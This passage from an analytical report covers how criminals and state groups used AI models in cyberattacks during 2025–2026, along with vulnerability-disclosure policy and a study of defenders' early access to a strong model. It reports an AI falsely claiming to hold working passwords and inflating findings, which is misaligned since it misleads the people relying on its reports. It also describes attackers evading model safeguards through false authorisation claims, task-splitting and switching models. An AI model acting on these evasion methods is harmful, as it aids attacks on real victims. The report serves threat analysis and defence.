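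Other evidence comes from material that criminals left exposed online by mistake. Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, collected logs of what attackers had typed into coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Biasini (2026) analysed the logs in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* and told Axios that the attackers had exposed them by accident (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar found an open folder belonging to affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google found an open server running an automated attack system called exploit_agent.

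The company Gambit Security found a server that a new ransomware gang called Aur0ra had left open, according to Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies*. Gambit also investigated the theft of millions of citizens' records from Mexican government agencies, which Live Science covered in *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*.

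Files like these are unusually revealing because their owners did not expect anyone else to read them. But they come from careless criminals, and careful ones may use AI differently. The files can also be ambiguous. Talos found extensive AI use on the server of a Turkish speaker who had hijacked hundreds of computers to mine cryptocurrency, but none of the recovered conversations linked AI to the mining software. Someone who knew only that the attacker used AI might have wrongly counted this as an AI attack.

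Incident responders, whom victims call in after a break-in, see the damage but usually not the attacker's tools. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu describes how the security company Bitdefender inferred from the timing of commands that an attacker was using AI. The attacker, an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group, had broken into a British school group's network. In nine cases where a command failed, the attacker tried again 40 to 101 seconds later, whether they had changed one word or rewritten the whole command. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu concluded that a person was probably choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries. Some commands also contained errors typical of a model working from memory. Bitdefender could not tell which model the attacker used or whether someone was copying its answers by hand.

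None of these methods can give a total. Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had broken into, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). For Aur0ra, Reuters confirmed at least seven breached companies, while the title of OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks* gives a higher figure. Adding up the published cases would not give a total either, because two companies may have reported the same criminals under different names.

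Investigators also haven't observed the same gang attacking similar victims without AI, so Anthropic's statements that AI made an attacker faster or let them reach more victims are informed judgements rather than measurements. Nobody knows how many cases investigators missed. An increase in reports could mean more AI-assisted crime or just more people looking for it. Most of the companies that publish these reports sell security products, AI models or both.

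### The main cases

| Attacker | AI model | Targets | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small group, December 2025 to February 2026 | Claude, through Claude Code, and GPT-4.1 | Nine Mexican government agencies | Stole millions of citizens' records | Live Science |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-extortion group | Claude models below the Mythos class | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Stole data, then demanded payment | Anthropic |
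| A lone French-speaking hacktivist, spring 2026 | Claude models below the Mythos class | 42 organisations, mainly in European politics and media | Got inside at least 14 | Anthropic |
| Aur0ra, April and May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, through Cursor | A Belgian chemical company and others | Breached at least seven companies | OODA Loop |
| A French-speaking thief of passwords and keys | Unknown | 9,180 internet addresses | Took data from 54 systems | Biasini |
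| INC and The Gentlemen affiliates | Commercial models from several developers' catalogue | An estimated 62 organisations | Stole data and prepared ransomware attacks | The Hacker News |
| A 3AM affiliate, September 2026 | Unknown | British schools | Broke into one network and spread to other schools | Baciu |
| The operator of exploit_agent | Several leading models and some run locally | Mainly French media, entertainment and education websites | Stole data from an undisclosed number of victims | Markovic |

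### Speed and the number of victims

The best evidence that AI speeds up an attack comes from the case of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. One of them, a French speaker, used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. Ordinary software can do that search, but it is harder to work out what a stolen key gives access to in an unfamiliar company's systems. According to Anthropic, the operators gave Claude a general goal, such as getting data out, and often did not understand the victim's systems themselves.

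One affiliate went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider and took the data of about 200 of its customers. The same operation, in which AI agents did nearly all of the work, collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. These tokens let their holder into an account without a password.

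These figures need some caution, because skilled human intruders have also taken over networks within hours. The number of customers affected, 200, reflects the choice of victim at least as much as the use of AI, since one software provider can hold data for many firms. Clop reached far more organisations through MOVEit in 2023. AI's clearest contribution was labour, since sorting through the systems of 40 companies in a day and a half would once have needed a team.

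Google's September threat report also describes AI saving time at the start of an attack. A criminal used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider.

People still controlled much of the work. The INC and Gentlemen affiliates wrote separate instructions for each victim and reviewed every step before the AI carried it out. Their folder held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions. Reviewing so much limits how many victims one person can handle, but the attacks still did harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed each step in several of its most serious cases. Across its cases, people also decided whom to attack and how to make money from the attacks.

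Anthropic concludes that AI has cut the cost of an attack while leaving the likely payoff about the same, so attackers can now profit from victims who were once not worth the effort. Murphy and Stone predicted this in 2025. The cases fit the prediction but do not test it, because schools and small firms were common ransomware victims long before AI agents existed. Testing it would require data on whether attackers now choose smaller or poorer victims than they used to.

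### How much skill an attacker still needs

Anthropic and Talos seem to disagree about how much an attacker's skill still matters. Anthropic says that attackers no longer need much skill to carry out sophisticated attacks. Biasini, of Talos, found that what attackers could do with AI depended largely on the skill they already had.

The thief who searched 9,180 addresses shows what a moderately skilled person gained from AI. The thief got in through React2Shell, a publicly known flaw in the website toolkit React. An AI tool helped turn published research on the flaw into an automated system for collecting passwords, keys and source code. Biasini rated this person as an average operator and a fairly weak programmer. The software had mislabelled flaws, duplicated code and features that did not work, but it still collected data from 54 systems, which can be good enough for an attacker who doesn't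 mind failing at more than 99% of targets.

Others had less success. One man who ran a bulk email operation relied on a model to build almost everything. His system for proving where his emails came from was broken for the whole recorded period, Gmail began to restrict his messages, and the model spent much of its time fixing faults that its own changes had caused. A junior security tester in Brazil, who may have had permission for some of the work, had a model try about 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked.

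At the other extreme, Talos found a framework called Hephaestus that carried out whole break-ins unattended over several months, mostly in Southeast Asia. Its operators had divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents. Talos could not always tell whether the people behind such tools were criminals or paid testers, but the difference in ability was obvious. Axios reports that skilled hackers gained most from AI in tasks such as automated searches for zero-days.

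The two findings are compatible. AI has raised what weak attackers can achieve, but skilled attackers still achieve more with the same model. The hacktivist case may show that one person can now do the work of a team, but Anthropic does not report what this person could do before using AI. A skilled programmer would have gained less from AI than a beginner who achieved the same thing.

Biasini's finding may also soon be outdated. His novices got stuck when they could not diagnose a fault or tell the model what to try next, and the newest models need much less help with either, as the cyber ranges showed.

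### New flaws

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed the first zero-day exploit that Google believed had been developed with AI. Several well-known criminal groups had been planning to use it against many organisations at once. The exploit used a flaw in a popular free tool for managing computer systems through a web browser, and it let an attacker skip the second login step, such as entering a code sent to a phone. Google told the vendor about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

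Google's evidence that AI was involved came from the exploit's code, which contained many textbook-style explanatory notes and an invented severity score for the flaw. Google had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, but did not believe the model was its own Gemini.

The evidence that AI wrote the code is stronger than the evidence that AI found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the program. Google's argument that AI found it is based on the type of flaw. A programmer had built in an exception that defeated the login rule. Fuzzers look for crashes and tend to miss such logic errors, but a model can find them by reading the code and identifying parts that contradict each other.

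The lone hacktivist also had an exploit for a new flaw in the website software WordPress. The exploit created an administrator account without a valid password, and it succeeded on at least four websites. Anthropic saw the person use Claude to develop and correct it, so nobody has to infer the use of AI from the style of the code.

These two cases show that criminals did not need a Mythos-class model to exploit previously undocumented flaws. They also show that attackers need more than a new flaw. The exploit Google found required a valid username and password. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 organisations, so most of those break-ins probably did not begin with a new flaw. An exposed search function on one campaign-management platform leaked about 140,000 records, some of which contained people's political opinions.

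### Known flaws and stolen passwords

Most of the other break-ins began with something defenders could have fixed. Anthropic says none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique, and lists stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails among the usual ways in. The INC and Gentlemen affiliates exploited three known flaws, including one with a 2024 CVE number. SOCRadar thought reused passwords helped the affiliates most. At one victim, a single password opened the remote-access system, the servers, the backups and the tools for managing security.

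John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, similarly told Matthews that attackers in general mostly go after known, unfixed problems, but faster and on a larger scale. The true share of new flaws may be somewhat higher than the reports suggest, because investigators can recognise a known flaw from its traces more easily than one that nobody has described. Stolen passwords, however, appear in every kind of report, including those based on the criminals' own files.

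Google's discovery of exploit_agent in November shows why AI may make known flaws more useful to criminals. Without needing human approval at any step, the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) notes that Google's September report had found no fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets. Google thinks criminals may find it more efficient to work from patches than to search whole programs for zero-days.

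Defenders who use a head start to find flaws early still have to publish patches, and a system like exploit_agent can use each patch to try to build an exploit. If Project Glasswing partners fix a thousand extra flaws, organisations that install the fixes are safer, but those that don't may face attacks on flaws that criminals would never have found by themselves.

It isn't clear how well exploit_agent worked. The server held data stolen from victims, but some of it may have come from ordinary tools that were also on the server, for guessing passwords and removing other hackers' software. A note in its settings, written in Russian, called the system a pilot. Google also warned that defenders waste time checking large numbers of AI-written exploits that do not work.

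Other automated tools are already in wider use. ARTEX, a program that lets AI agents carry out security tests, is free for anyone to download, whereas criminals had to steal or copy Cobalt Strike. In November the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, health care, energy and other sectors. Google told Markovic that such tools currently "trade stealth for velocity", meaning they are fast but leave traces that defenders can spot.

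### Why no Mythos-class model appears in these cases

Anthropic says that only one of the misuse cases in its report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. In that case, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skill through distillation. The hackers in the report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Anthropic's less protected models.

The absence covers only part of the period of Anthropic's cases, which run from December 2025 to August 2026. Mythos Preview came out in April, and only approved organisations could use it. Fable 5 was on public sale for about nine weeks of the period, so criminals had little time to learn to misuse it and Anthropic had little time to catch them.

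Hacking cases may be absent because Fable's safeguards stopped criminals, or because criminals didn't need Fable. Zhipu's failure supports the first explanation, because Zhipu was determined but still failed and moved to models with weaker protection. Aur0ra supports the second, because its break-ins needed only Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much weaker model from 2025. Both explanations are probably partly right, and Anthropic's statement can't show which matters more.

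Biasini found that ordinary safeguards offered attackers little resistance on any of the platforms he studied. Attackers often got past them by claiming, without support, that the work was allowed. When a model did refuse, attackers could turn to another. A Spanish-speaking criminal who targeted cryptocurrency apps was refused, switched to a model without restrictions and then copied a database of more than 1,300 users. Fable's stricter filters may therefore have sent some criminals elsewhere without preventing their attacks.

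Anthropic also cannot report how criminals use other developers' models. Criminals could have used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on short hacking tasks. Google has not publicly identified the leading models connected to exploit_agent, and no developer keeps records of what people do with an open-weight model on their own machines. This lack of records is most worrying for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that performed like Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

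Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights only in November, so the lack of reported attacks is still very weak evidence that none have happened. Aur0ra's known attacks ended on 21 May and became public 14 weeks later, on 27 August. With the same delay, the first attacks made with the downloaded Kimi weights would become public in about February 2027.

### What a stronger model would change for a gang

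To collect a ransom, a gang has to break into a victim's network, negotiate a payment and launder the money. The slowest stage limits how many ransoms it can collect. Suppose a gang can break into 8 firms a month, negotiate with 12 and launder 15 payments, and that every victim pays. It collects 8 ransoms a month. If a Mythos-class model doubles its break-ins to 16, the gang collects 12, or 50% more. Doubling break-ins again adds nothing unless the gang also hires more negotiators or uses AI to negotiate.

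The gang would still benefit from the extra break-ins, because it could choose the 12 richest of the 16 victims or sell its access to the others. It could also use new flaws to break into firms that patch promptly and don't reuse passwords, and these firms often have more money. Gangs short of skilled intruders would gain the most. For example, the INC and Gentlemen affiliates had mixed results against large companies' security software, and a stronger model might improve those results.

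The need for people to negotiate ransoms may not limit gangs for long. Anthropic describes a dating-app fraud in which Claude, posing as thousands of people, sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operators needed real people only for tasks such as live video calls. Negotiating a ransom with a company's lawyers is harder than flirting with strangers, but much of it also happens in writing.

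Laundering looks harder to automate because it depends on exchanges, banks and people willing to handle stolen money. AI can help with parts of it, and one criminal in Anthropic's report used bots to open verified accounts at exchanges. Large payments still attract attention, however, so a gang that struggles to launder them might prefer many small ransoms to a few large ones, which would put more small firms at risk. It could also sell stolen data, as one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did through an online shop for payment-card records.

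The lone hacktivist published stolen data on people connected to a political movement, which anyone could search by name, and tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. Getting in is the main obstacle for a hacktivist like this, who has no payment to negotiate or launder. Up to 28 of the 42 organisations on the target list kept the attacker out, and a model that could find new flaws in their software might have given the attacker access to many of those 28.

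## Reported use of AI by states and their contractors

The limits on a gang's income don't apply to intelligence agencies, because they don't have to negotiate ransoms or launder payments. An agency can spend a year getting into one ministry and be satisfied with a few useful documents. It can keep a flaw secret for years, as the private group in Ablon and Bogart's study did, and it can enter a network long before it has any reason to do damage there.

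States have more ways to get a model than criminal groups do. They can pay to train one or make companies under their control help. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work, and Chinese companies make several of the best open-weight models. When an agency runs such a model on its own computers, the developer has no record of how it is used. US companies found most of the known cases by monitoring their own products, so these cases probably leave out much of what China does with AI and nearly everything the United States does.

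### Early entry: Volt Typhoon

In May 2023, Microsoft and the US government disclosed that a Chinese state group, which Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had broken into infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. By February 2024, US agencies had confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and found that the group had been inside some networks for at least five years. Many of the targets held few secrets worth stealing, and the agencies concluded that China was preparing to disrupt essential services in a crisis or war. China denies involvement, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that US officials had taken Chinese officials' remarks at a private meeting in Geneva as an indirect admission.

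One victim was a small public electric and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. According to the security company Dragos, the intruders were in the utility's network for more than 300 days.

Volt Typhoon usually got in through flaws in internet-facing equipment such as routers and firewalls. Once inside, it used stolen passwords and Windows' built-in administration tools, which left little malicious software for antivirus programs to find. Investigators reported no use of AI.

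Giving defenders a head start with a new model helps less if intruders are already in their networks. A patch closes the way in, but an intruder who has working passwords can stay, so defenders need to search for intruders as well as flaws. AI could also help a state keep access to more networks at once by checking that stolen passwords still work and that victims haven't replaced their equipment. A lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence about states than about criminals, because a gang reveals itself when it demands payment, while a state could use a Mythos-class model for years before anyone noticed.

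### The campaign of September 2025

Anthropic detected the best-known case of state hackers using AI in mid-September 2025. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, which attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

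The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing passwords, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms. People chose the targets and approved the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to steal. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

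Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but did not explain what it had counted. The person's share of the time in that example was only about 3 or 4%. But choosing the victim and deciding what to steal matter more than the few minutes they take would suggest, so neither figure measures how well the attack would have gone without skilled people.

Claude also falsely claimed to have working passwords and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. They relied mostly on free security-testing tools and wrote their own code mainly to connect those tools to Claude.

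Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised the company for publishing no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, which others could have checked against their own records. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which had claimed thousands of requests per second, to say there were thousands in total, often several per second.

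Tentler's objection looks weaker now that Talos has found the Hephaestus framework carrying out break-ins unattended and models have taken over whole simulated networks. Beaumont's objection still stands, because Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the evidence that linked the group to the Chinese government, so outsiders cannot verify the attribution.

### A Russian group that rebuilt its malware

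Outsiders have more to check in a Russian case, GTG-20006, which Anthropic described in its September 2026 report. Anthropic published technical traces, and Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods in July. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The group planned attacks on, scouted or attacked more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It did not get into all of them. It took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the drone's components and suppliers. To reach travellers connected with Ukraine, it broke into at least three companies that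 run hotel Wi-Fi. In North Africa, it took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority.

GTG-20006's AI agents did much of the routine work, from registering web addresses to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also kept the group's malware usable. Security products recognise malware partly by features of earlier copies, so a detected tool used to be out of action until its programmers rewrote it. The agents watched for detections, then changed and rebuilt each detected program until the security product no longer recognised it. A person stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

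Anthropic concludes that AI has, "at least in theory", shifted the burden back onto defenders. Rebuilding a program disguises it but does much less to hide what an intruder does with it, such as copying a whole mailbox or logging in from a new device, so defenders who watch for such behaviour are less affected than those who rely on recognising files.

The group gained access mainly by tricking people into approving a sign-in through a cloud email service's normal login process. Finding and fixing more software flaws would not have stopped this. The agents ran on Claude models below the Mythos class, so a state agency got considerable help from AI without using a restricted model.

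### Students with an exploit workshop

GTG-10007, another group in the September report, worked on flaws directly. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Anthropic says two of the operators were undergraduates, while CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the whole operation as the work of two Chinese undergraduates. One of the two students had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

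The group had Claude search for flaws around the clock. Agents reverse-engineered the software of firewalls and similar equipment, suggested where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tried them on copies in the group's laboratory. This produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month, though Anthropic does not report how many proved to be real, new and exploitable. The group also found several unknown flaws in a major product for detecting intrusions and confirmed them in its own tests. Volt Typhoon usually gained access through network equipment of this kind.

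GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Its automated scouting covered foreign governments in Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, but the operators directed all their hands-on break-ins at victims inside China.

It is hard to tell whom the operators worked for. They used thirteen AI agents to collect public material on subjects such as US military contracts and foreign military doctrine, and another program to rewrite it in the style of intelligence reports. This looks like work for a state customer, but the operators also broke into Chinese companies, which does not. Anthropic does not name an agency that gave the orders. The operators may have been contractors, people hoping to become contractors, or students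 who sold whatever they could. The leaked i-Soon documents showed a market in which such people could find buyers.

### Google's findings on other groups

Google monitors a different product and also investigates break-ins for clients. In late 2025, its Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers using AI mainly to save time researching targets, writing deceptive messages and developing malware. By May 2026, it was reporting that groups linked to China and North Korea were particularly interested in using AI to find security flaws. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* covers Google's next report, from September.

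| Group | Linked to | Reported use of AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC2814 | China | Looked for flaws in router software and a file-transfer system | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| APT27 | China | Developed software that probably manages a network for hiding where attacks come from | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| An unnamed group | China (suspected) | Ran automated attack tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
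| Basin Castle | China | Profiled targets, wrote malicious software and fixed commands that failed during break-ins | SecurityWeek |
| APT45 | North Korea | Sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| UNC1069 | North Korea | Supported the theft of cryptocurrency | SecurityWeek |
| APT42 | Iran | Found email addresses and translated deceptive messages | SecurityWeek |

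APT45's use may be the most significant of these. Google thinks the group could not practically have built such a large collection of exploits without AI. The exploits were all for known flaws, so they mainly threaten organisations that patch late.

Chinese groups have also tried to automate whole attacks. One asked Google's Gemini model to help design a system that would examine a network and decide what to do next, according to SecurityBrief US. Another used several models to write exploits and correct errors. In November, Google again reported that a China-linked group was building an automated attack system, probably for espionage (Otto 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google has not tied exploit_agent, the system that ran attacks unattended, to any state.

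TrendAI's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) likewise reports that China-aligned groups used AI to improve exploits in the first half of the year. None of these reports identifies a state break-in that began with a new flaw found by AI in widely used software. Criminals had the first zero-day that Google believed AI had helped develop. States have more reason than criminals to keep such a flaw hidden, and would probably use it on fewer targets.

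### China's two-day rule

Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required makers of software and network equipment to report any flaw in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. The rules also restrict publishing details before a fix is ready, and forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Chinese media reported that the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business in December 2021 because the company had not promptly told it about a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to Log4j's maintainers.

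A government can use early reports to warn power companies and hospitals. But two days is rarely long enough to write and distribute a patch, so the ministry receives reports of flaws that can still be exploited. Researchers writing for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found in 2023 that a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, had access to these reports. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-days. The timing fits, but Microsoft could not show that any particular exploit came from a mandatory report.

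Under the same rule, the state could learn of far more flaws as defenders use AI to search their own code. If a Chinese manufacturer checks its code with a model and finds 200 flaws in a week, it must report all 200 almost at once, however long the repairs take. It is less clear how far the rule applies to foreign companies that sell in China, including some Project Glasswing partners.

### How the United States decides

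The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers flaws that government agencies find or buy, and leaves private companies free to report theirs to whomever they like. An agency with a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Representatives of the intelligence agencies, the military, law enforcement and civilian departments such as Commerce and Energy then consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how useful it is for spying. The government aims to tell the vendor within seven working days if they decide to disclose the flaw, and they review any decision to keep a flaw secret every year.

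Some flaws never reach this group. An agency may have promised a supplier or a foreign partner to keep the details secret. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers and said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten of them had already been through the process in earlier years, which suggests that agencies had kept them for a while. The government did not publish how many flaws it was still keeping.

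A committee can review a few dozen flaws a year for disclosure, but Mythos Preview found thousands of serious ones within weeks. Even at ten decisions a week, 2,000 flaws would take almost four years. Michael Daniel, who oversaw the review process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the coming surge in AI-discovered flaws requires changes to it. One option would be to disclose every flaw automatically unless an agency makes a case for an exception within days.

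The government has also started Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for security flaws. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the promises made about it were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

### The NSA's use of Mythos

The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that Anthropic engineers at the NSA were helping the agency use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). It is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only adapted the model.

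US intelligence agencies have also used Mythos for defence. In a test under Project Glasswing, it found flaws in highly secure government systems within hours, according to an anonymous official cited in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June, citing the head of the NSA, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The official cautioned that finding the flaws within hours did not mean the model could exploit them as quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

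A state that depends on a company's model can lose access to it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits. The Pentagon had earlier classified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk because the company wanted to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. Disputes like these give governments a reason to want models that no company can limit or withdraw.

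The United States may also get a short head start. An executive order that President Trump signed in early June set up a voluntary arrangement in which the government can spend up to a month checking the most advanced models for security risks before their public release. An agency that took part could also use the models during that month to look for software flaws, and neither the vendors nor the public would know which flaws it had kept secret.

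### Is such a state a well-intentioned holder?

One argument for keeping some software flaws secret is that agencies can use them to gather intelligence. EternalBlue brought the NSA years of valuable intelligence, and some information, such as a rival's plans for an attack, may be impossible to get any other way. Rivals will also keep collecting flaws even if the United States discloses all of its own. And if outsiders rarely find the same flaw, reporting it to the vendor stops few attackers from using it.

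When a state keeps a software vulnerability secret, everyone who uses the product stays exposed, including the country's own hospitals and its allies. The exploit can also leak, as EternalBlue did, or an opponent can learn it by watching an attack. The owners of the exposed systems get no say in the decision and usually never hear about it.

AI weakens the argument that outsiders rarely find the same flaw. Suppose they find it at a constant rate r per month. The chance that somebody has found it after t months is:

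1 − e^(−rt)

At the 5.7% a year in Ablon and Bogart's records, the chance that someone else finds the flaw is about 16% after three years. At a hypothetical rate of 5% a month, it is 45% after one year and 83% after three. The agency loses its exploit if the vendor finds the flaw, and if a criminal finds it, people get hurt by a flaw that the government could have had fixed. Faster rediscovery therefore makes it riskier to keep flaws for years.

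An agency might respond by using flaws quickly and relying on AI to find replacements. Each flaw would stay secret for less time, but the agency would always have others to use. It could also argue that reporting one flaw hardly matters when there are thousands more. That is true of an obscure product with many other flaws, but each fix matters more in a heavily searched product such as Chrome, where one fix can break a whole exploit chain.

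A state that both defends and attacks is therefore a well-intentioned holder only for the flaws it reports. The NSA adds to defenders' head start when it uses Mythos to find and repair flaws in American systems, but not when it keeps secret a flaw in widely used software. Even a high disclosure rate can leave many flaws secret. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, and that vendors had fixed some of the others first. If a model found 1,000 flaws and the NSA disclosed the same share, up to 90 would remain secret. The NSA also did not say how long it had used the disclosed flaws before reporting them.

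### Which states gain most

Leading states already find zero-days, so AI mostly helps them find more. Weaker states and small contractors may gain an ability they could not previously afford. If AI raised a leading agency's output from 20 exploits a year to 40 and a small contractor's from one to ten, the contractor's output would grow tenfold, but the agency would still gain more exploits (20, compared with nine).

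GTG-10007 is the best evidence that small groups gain a lot from AI. A team that included undergraduates ran a search for flaws that would once have needed experienced specialists. However, their confirmed results abroad were modest, and nobody outside the group has shown how many of the appliance flaws were real. They also studied in a relevant department and had contacts in the security industry, so they were not typical beginners.

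A leading agency can do more with each exploit because its staff know the target, can finish an attack that a model only partly completes, and can stay hidden for years. GTG-20006 combined AI with a clear idea of which officials and drone manufacturers mattered to Russia. Volt Typhoon needed patience and discipline to stay in networks for so long, and a contractor paid by the job has less reason to show either. Preparing sabotage also takes knowledge of a particular plant's equipment, which a weaker state may lack.

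Access to models also used to favour the leading states. According to Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025*, North Korea and Russia were struggling to keep pace in AI and would probably rely on other countries' platforms, while Chinese groups would use domestic ones. GTG-20006's use of Claude fits that forecast. Kimi K3.1 Pro's published weights have since given weaker states a model they can run without a foreign company monitoring their use, if they can get the hardware.

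On present evidence, AI proportionally increases the abilities of weaker states and contractors the most, but the leading states remain the greater danger to well-defended critical systems. If more groups could carry out sophisticated attacks, the leading states would be harder to deter, because a government cannot safely retaliate when it doesn't know who attacked it. Anthropic warns that investigators can no longer use an attack's sophistication to tell a state agency from a lone criminal.

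## What happened when defenders had the model first

From April 2026, a group of mostly American organisations could use a Mythos-class model to search their software for flaws, while most criminals and states had nothing as good. Software makers publish many of the flaws they fix, so outsiders can count these organisations' disclosures and compare them with those of companies that Anthropic excluded.

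*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a November 2026 paper by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, compares 13 Glasswing firms mainly with 267 Chinese firms. The 13 are Anthropic, its 11 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. None of the 267 could join the programme because Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025.

### The before-and-after comparison

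Mosk counted the flaws disclosed in each firm's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026, six months before the April launch and six months after it. Comparing only the Glasswing firms' totals before and after the launch could have been misleading, because public AI models were improving too and might have increased disclosures everywhere. Comparing the two groups only after the launch would also have been misleading, because the average Glasswing firm already disclosed 29 flaws a month and the average Chinese firm fewer than one.

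He therefore compared how fast the two groups' disclosures grew. If one group's disclosures triple while the other's grow by half, the estimate is that access doubled disclosures, since 3 divided by 1.5 is 2. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the right answer only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Project Glasswing, which nobody can observe directly.

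Mosk ran a placebo test of this assumption, repeating the calculation on data from October 2024 to September 2025 as if the launch had happened in April 2025, a year early. If big American firms' disclosures normally grew faster than Chinese firms', the fake launch would also have appeared to have an effect. The estimate was −3%, well within what chance would produce. He also found no sign that China had begun to hold back more flaws after the real launch, which would have exaggerated the effect of access. Chinese vendors disclosed more of their own flaws after the launch (62 a month, up from 46).

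### More disclosures, including serious flaws

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 more flaws per firm each month. Because the estimate is based on only 13 firms, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 240%. The increase does not depend on any single company. Without Google, for example, it is still about 100%.

The 120% figure weights small and large firms equally. In a version that gives more weight to firms with many flaws, disclosures more than tripled, because they grew fastest at some of the largest firms. Microsoft's disclosures rose from about 100 a month before the launch to 592 a month between June and September, and Google's rose from 70 to 671. The Linux Foundation's hardly changed.

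| Kind of flaw | Glasswing firms' disclosures after access, relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| All flaws | 2.2 times as many |
| High-impact flaws | 2.5 times |
| Flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely without an account | 2.1 times |
| Memory errors, which AI finds most easily | 1.9 times |
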